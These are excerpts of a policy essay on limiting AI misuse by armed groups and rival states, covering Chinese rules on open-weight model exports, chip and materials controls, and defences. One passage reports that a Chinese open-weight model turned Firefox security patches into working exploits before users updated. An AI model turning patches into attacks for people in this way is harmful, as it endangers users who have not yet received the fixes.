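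Nearly all of the strongest open-weight models come from China, so Chinese rules may matter more than American ones. China could, for example, require its companies to get a licence before they export advanced AI. If such controls exempted models that were already public, they would add paperwork for Chinese companies working abroad, but armed groups could still download the models they use now. Controls that also covered new releases could do more, but they would conflict with China's strategy. @IT reports that China treats open-weight models as a means of leading the world in AI by 2030 and funds their developers, including through a state fund of about $8 billion.

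Even if AI reduces the number of skilled people an organisation needs, controls on materials and parts can make it harder to get everything else. They remain the strongest response to the spread of nuclear weapons, because AI can't supply uranium. But they also slow legitimate trade, and they do little against hacking or small drones, whose parts are widely sold.

Controls on advanced chips affect the balance between strong states, because they limit how many copies of a model a rival state can run and how large a model it can train. They are much harder to use against an armed group that needs only one server. Anthropic supports the controls as a way to protect democracies' lead in computing power and slow authoritarian states, but it competes with the Chinese developers they would hold back. The controls also reduce chip makers' sales and give China a reason to build its own industry.

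Better defences raise the threshold without changing any of the four premises, as when the state in the opening example improved its air defences. They work whichever model the attacker used, and whether or not a company or an inspector noticed. Defence against hacking increasingly depends on speed. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3, another Chinese open-weight model, turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the update. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Software makers can respond by delivering fixes sooner after publishing them, but this leaves less time for testing.

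The main objection to relying on defences is that they protect only those who can pay for them. A town in north-eastern Nigeria can't buy missile interceptors as Saudi Arabia can, yet it may be the more likely target of an armed group's first guided weapon. Such towns would gain more from cheap defences against small drones than from another layer of missile defence around a capital.
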